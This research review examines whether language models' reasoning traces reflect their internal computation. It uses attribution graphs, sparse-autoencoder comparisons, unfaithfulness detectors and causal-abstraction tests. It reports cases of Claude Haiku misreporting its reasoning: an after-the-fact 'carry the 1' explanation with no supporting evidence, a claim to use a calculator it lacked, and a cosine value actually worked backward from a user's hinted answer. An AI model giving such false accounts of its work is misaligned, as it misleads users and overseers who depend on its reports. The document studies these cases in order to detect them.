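Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find out how Haiku adds 36 and 59, a sum it can do in a single pass. The model estimates the size of the answer and computes its last digit in parallel.

On the route for size, features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the route for the last digit, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

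Ameisen and colleagues, who also describe a third route of intermediate precision, tested this account in the real model. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, which is roughly the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. So the two routes are fairly independent, as the graph suggests, though the graph doesn't predict every digit.

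The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. Its reply described the method taught in schools, saying it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and then added the tens. The graph for the one-word answer contained the same features as before, including the estimate of size, and showed no sign of a carried 1.

The explanation is partly true, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it leaves out the estimate of the sum and adds a carrying step for which the researchers found no evidence. They suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by whatever method training produces, so its explanations need not match its method.

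Haiku gave this explanation after answering, so it isn't a reasoning trace and could not have helped produce the 95. If Haiku had written "carry the 1" before answering, it could have used the 1, just as the multiplication model that Zhu, Wang and Sui trained used a written carry. This example is evidence against trusting explanations given after an answer, but it doesn't show that working written before the answer is false.

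Some of Haiku's addition features keep their meaning in different kinds of text. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9 and the volume number ends in 6, so the publication year must end in 5, and the model writes 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998. A claim of stable meaning needs this kind of evidence, although this example concerns a feature rather than a written word.

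### Three traces compared with their graphs

Lindsey and colleagues then applied the method to written working, choosing three examples in which they expected different results.

In one problem, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and as far as the graph shows, it did compute that root. When the researchers varied the answer suggested by the user, Haiku still wrote 8 and reached the right result, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

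Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it didn't have one, and gave a number. The researchers found no calculation in the graph that could have led to the number, and concluded that the model was guessing. They can't rule out a calculation that their method missed, such as one that favours digits common among cosines.

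In the third example, the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku wrote steps that led to those instead.

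This last trace meets the use condition but fails the report condition. It falsely presents 0.8 as the result of calculating a cosine. The model actually chose 0.8 because multiplying it by 5 gives 4, so its plan depended on the number's ordinary value. If the researchers had changed the 0.8 in the text to 0.6, the model would probably have continued with 3, though they didn't try this. In that case, a test that only edits the text would have missed the false report.

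Unlike the hint test, the graphs also let the researchers see which written number the hint had affected and by what calculation. The graphs didn't show why the model used the hint, because they take attention as given.

Three examples can't show how common each kind of trace is. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. They also had a good idea of what they would find in these traces beforehand. Someone checking an ordinary trace for an unknown problem wouldn't have that advantage.

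### Shared concepts and causal reliance

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare larger numbers of traces automatically. In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues asked in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* whether a model uses the same concepts with a trace as without one. They ran five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model answered once directly and once after its own trace. In both passes, the same autoencoder split the activations at the answer into features.

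They measured how much the two sets of features overlapped. Then they removed the shared features from the direct pass and calculated

Δp = p(answer) − p(answer with the shared features removed).

The overlap was fairly high, but it hardly predicted the effect. Among examples with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Researchers who only compare a trace with a list of active concepts will therefore learn little about what the answer depends on.

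Removing the shared features as a group lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of features active in only one pass, which had almost no effect. For Qwen3-8B on a set of logic questions, removing the shared features had 96% of the effect of removing every active feature. The magnitude of Δp was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a test at a single layer could be misleading.

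The paper goes too far in treating a high Δp as a sign of a faithful trace. The researchers used only examples in which the model gave the same answer with and without a trace. The model may not need the trace in these cases, and the shared features may just be those that any route to the answer activates. Removing the most active features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so features may be shared largely because they are strongly active. A trace with a made-up calculation but the right answer could also score well, because the test doesn't compare any written step with the computation behind it.

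The researchers also found that some shared concepts with a large effect never appeared in the trace. For a question about Chinese folk art, the shared features included one for examination-style text translated from Chinese. Readers wouldn't expect a trace to mention that. Leaving out a feature is a fault only when a reader would want to know about it, as with the suggested answer of 4 in Haiku's cosine problem.

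### Detecting errors and unfaithful traces

Two groups have built automatic detectors from attribution graphs. The detectors detect different things, and it is easy to confuse one that finds mistakes with one that finds false reports.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tried to predict whether a written step is correct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, built a graph of the computation for each step, and summarised each graph by properties such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and how densely they are connected. They then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using only these properties. The table gives the classifier's AUC (guessing scores 0.5) and the share of correct steps it wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of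 the mistakes.

| Task | AUC, graphs | AUC, best other method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% |
| True-or-false expressions | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% |
| School word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% |

The signs of a mistake differed from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of only 0.570 on word problems, although one trained on all three tasks did well on both. Even in the best case, the method raises enough false alarms that it is more useful for research than for checking traces in daily use. The researchers also say that it takes too much computing power for daily use.

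The researchers also corrected one of the model's mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14, when it should have added 7 first. The graph for this step contained a very active feature connected with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

In this example, the wrong step seems to have been an accurate report, because the model wrote that it was multiplying and a feature for multiplication was driving the step. A correct step can also be a false report, as when a model derives a number from a hint and the number happens to be right. Detecting mistakes therefore doesn't establish whether the report condition is met. The repair shows that a word in a trace and the feature behind it can agree, but this is a single case, observed in the model with transcoders replacing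 its original MLPs.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (May 2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect false reports directly. Attribution graphs for every token of a long trace take too much memory, so they pick a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change the rest of the sentence or what follows it. They build a small graph around those tokens and compress it into a vector. They take a second vector for the same sentence from the average activations in one middle layer. The detector then compares the two series of vectors across the whole trace, including how the sentences relate to one another. The larger the distance between the two series, the more likely the detector is to call the trace unfaithful.

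With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector was right on 69% of logic questions (compared with 57.5% for the best other method), 78% of questions about common misconceptions (68%), 77% of algebra problems (73.7%) and 78% of biomedical questions (70.2%). Selecting tokens took roughly half as much memory as the method of Zhao and colleagues, which ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

The detector's labels come from the human annotators of FaithCoT-Bench, as in most of the tests of VERITAS, so it learns to agree with those annotators. Its activations at least come from the kind of model that wrote the traces. The detector compares two vectors from inside the model, neither of which represents what a sentence means to a person. Training adjusts the comparison until traces labeled faithful have small distances and traces labeled unfaithful have large ones. A large distance is therefore a learned sign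 of what annotators object to, and can't show, for example, that a written remainder differs from the remainder inside the model. The detector also transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

All of these methods depend on translating activations into concepts people understand, such as "remainder" or "ends in 5". A good match is weaker evidence when researchers have more freedom in choosing the translation.

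Causal abstraction formally defines a good match between a proposed algorithm and a network's computation. Suppose researchers hypothesize that a network finds the greatest common divisor by computing a remainder, then dividing again. They choose a mapping from the network's activations to the remainder, then replace those activations with the corresponding ones from a run on another problem. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output what the algorithm would output with the other problem's remainder. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. If every swap for every variable produces the predicted output, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

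*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network can meet this standard for any algorithm if the translation can be any function. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations.

The reason is easiest to see in an untrained network. Even if the network can't divide, it produces a distinct activation for each pair of numbers. A flexible enough translation can list the right remainder for every activation. It can also convert "set the remainder to 148" into whichever activation happens to produce the output the algorithm predicts. The network would then pass the test even though the translation was doing the division.

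Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. Their task was to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. With flexible translations, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the swaps, as if they used an algorithm for the task. The same algorithm could be fitted to the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. More encouragingly, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so how simple a translation can be provides information that accuracy alone doesn't.

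The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, which read a variable from one or a few fixed directions. A linear translation can't contain a long list of answers, but it might miss information that a model stores non-linearly. Small networks trained on artificial tasks sometimes store information this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored causal variables non-linearly, though some variables take up several dimensions. Linear translations are thus a reasonable place to start, but failing to find a variable with them is weak evidence that it is absent.

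A translation might perform the computation itself rather than find it in the model. To guard against this, researchers should fix the translation's form before they see the results, fit it on one set of problems and test it on another. They should also try it on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is little evidence that the model performs the computation.

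The problem is much smaller for tests that edit the trace. When a researcher changes 147 to 148, arithmetic determines what the next line should be if the words have their ordinary meaning. Whether a model uses its words in their ordinary sense is in this respect a better-defined question than which algorithm it runs, because the language already supplies the translation. Researchers are again free to choose a translation if they find that the ordinary meaning fails and start looking for a code that fits. The rule "subtract ten" fits the shifted Catalan function exactly and is short, whereas a rule with a separate exception for every number would fit anything.

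### Reading the weights

Patching and attribution graphs cover only the prompts that researchers try, whereas an account of the weights could in principle support a claim about how a model treats a word in general. It could also help after further training, because researchers could look for the parts of the weights that had changed instead of repeating every experiment.

Researchers could decompose a model's weight matrices into sums of simpler parts, much as sparse autoencoders decompose activations. Only a few parts would matter for any one input. If the model used one part to read written remainders, researchers could remove it and check whether the model stopped following a written 147 but kept its other abilities.

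Ameisen and colleagues take a more limited approach, using the weights of their substitute model. For features s and t, they calculate a connection strength V(s, t) from the directions in which s writes and t reads, so it is the same on every prompt. These strengths could in principle form a wiring diagram for the whole model, but many of the strongest connections make no sense. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so V(s, t) can be large even if s and t are never active together and the connection never has any effect.

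To filter out such connections, the researchers multiply each strength by a measure of how often the features are active together:

filtered strength = V(s, t) × average of a(s) a(t) / average of a(t),

where a is a feature's activation and the averages cover a large sample of text. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the strongest connections then became much easier to interpret. The filter has drawbacks. It can make a very weak connection look important because the features are often active together, and it deals badly with features that suppress others. It also relies on activations from sample texts, so the result no longer comes from the weights alone, and rare contexts remain uncertain.

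The approach worked best on a narrow subject, the addition of small numbers. The researchers could extend their account of 36 + 59 to other sums by considering only the features involved in such additions. This goes beyond explaining a single prompt, but it is still far from showing what a model does with "remainder" or "wait" in every context. The calculation also uses transcoders, so their errors can carry over into its results.

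### A complete test for one number

Probes, edits and patches each make up for a weakness in another, so researchers can combine them on the line "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147" to test whether a written number matches the computation. Before they begin, they choose the layers, a linear form for the probe and the predictions they will count as successes.

1. *Decode the number.* They train a probe on other division problems to read the remainder from the activations at the written number. It would be trivial to recognise the token 147, so they train the probe on remainders in digits and test it on remainders in words. They repeat this with a randomly initialised copy of the model.
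2. *Edit the text.* They change 147 to 148 and let the model continue. Ordinary arithmetic predicts the line 462 = 3 × 148 + 18. They repeat this with other values, such as 150, which should lead to 462 = 3 × 150 + 12.
3. *Patch the state.* They restore the written 147, but change the part of the activation that the probe reads, so that it has the value it would have for 148. If the model uses this part as the remainder, it should continue as if the text contained 148.
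4. *Compare the effects.* Let M be the log-probability of the line with 148 minus that of the line with 147. The patch accounts for the following share of the edit's effect:

   (M patched − M original) / (M edited − M original).

If M is −6 originally, 6 after the edit and 3 after the patch, the share is 9/12, or 75%. The remaining quarter must depend on something the probe doesn't read.
5. *Trace the number back.* At the point just before the model writes the remainder, they replace its internal states for 1071 with those for 1073. If the model gets the remainder in the way the line implies, it should now write 149. They also add to the prompt a hint about the answer, and vary it to see whether the remainder changes with the hint instead.
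6. *Repeat the whole test.* They use other numbers, other wordings, and easy and hard problems, then test later checkpoints. At each checkpoint they try the old probe first and then a newly trained one, because further training of the model can move information to a different direction without removing it.

A single negative result rarely refutes a condition. If the probe fails, the remainder may be present in a form the probe can't detect. There would be strong evidence against the encoding condition if probes failed on the remainder but succeeded on other quantities known to be present, and if copying the complete state from a run with a different remainder also changed nothing the model wrote about the remainder. The activations would then distinguish one token from another without carrying the quantity the token stands for.

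The use condition fails for this number if the edit changes the next line in a consistent way that arithmetic doesn't predict. A model that continued from 148 with 462 = 3 × 138 + 48, and made the same shift with every other number, would be using the written numbers as a code. If the next line stays the same, the model may have recalculated the remainder from 1071 and 462, so researchers have to block its access to those numbers before concluding that it doesn't use the written one. A model that responds to the edit by writing that 148 is a mistake has interpreted the number in the ordinary way.

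To refute the report condition, researchers need to show that the written remainder came from somewhere other than the stated division. They would show this if the remainder stayed the same when they replaced 1071 inside the model but changed when they changed the hint. Haiku's 0.8 failed in this way. The model might still pass every other part of the test and go on to use the number correctly.

Stability is the easiest claim to refute, because a different result in one context or at one checkpoint is enough. Getting the same result in all of them supports the claim only for the kinds of context and training that the researchers tried.
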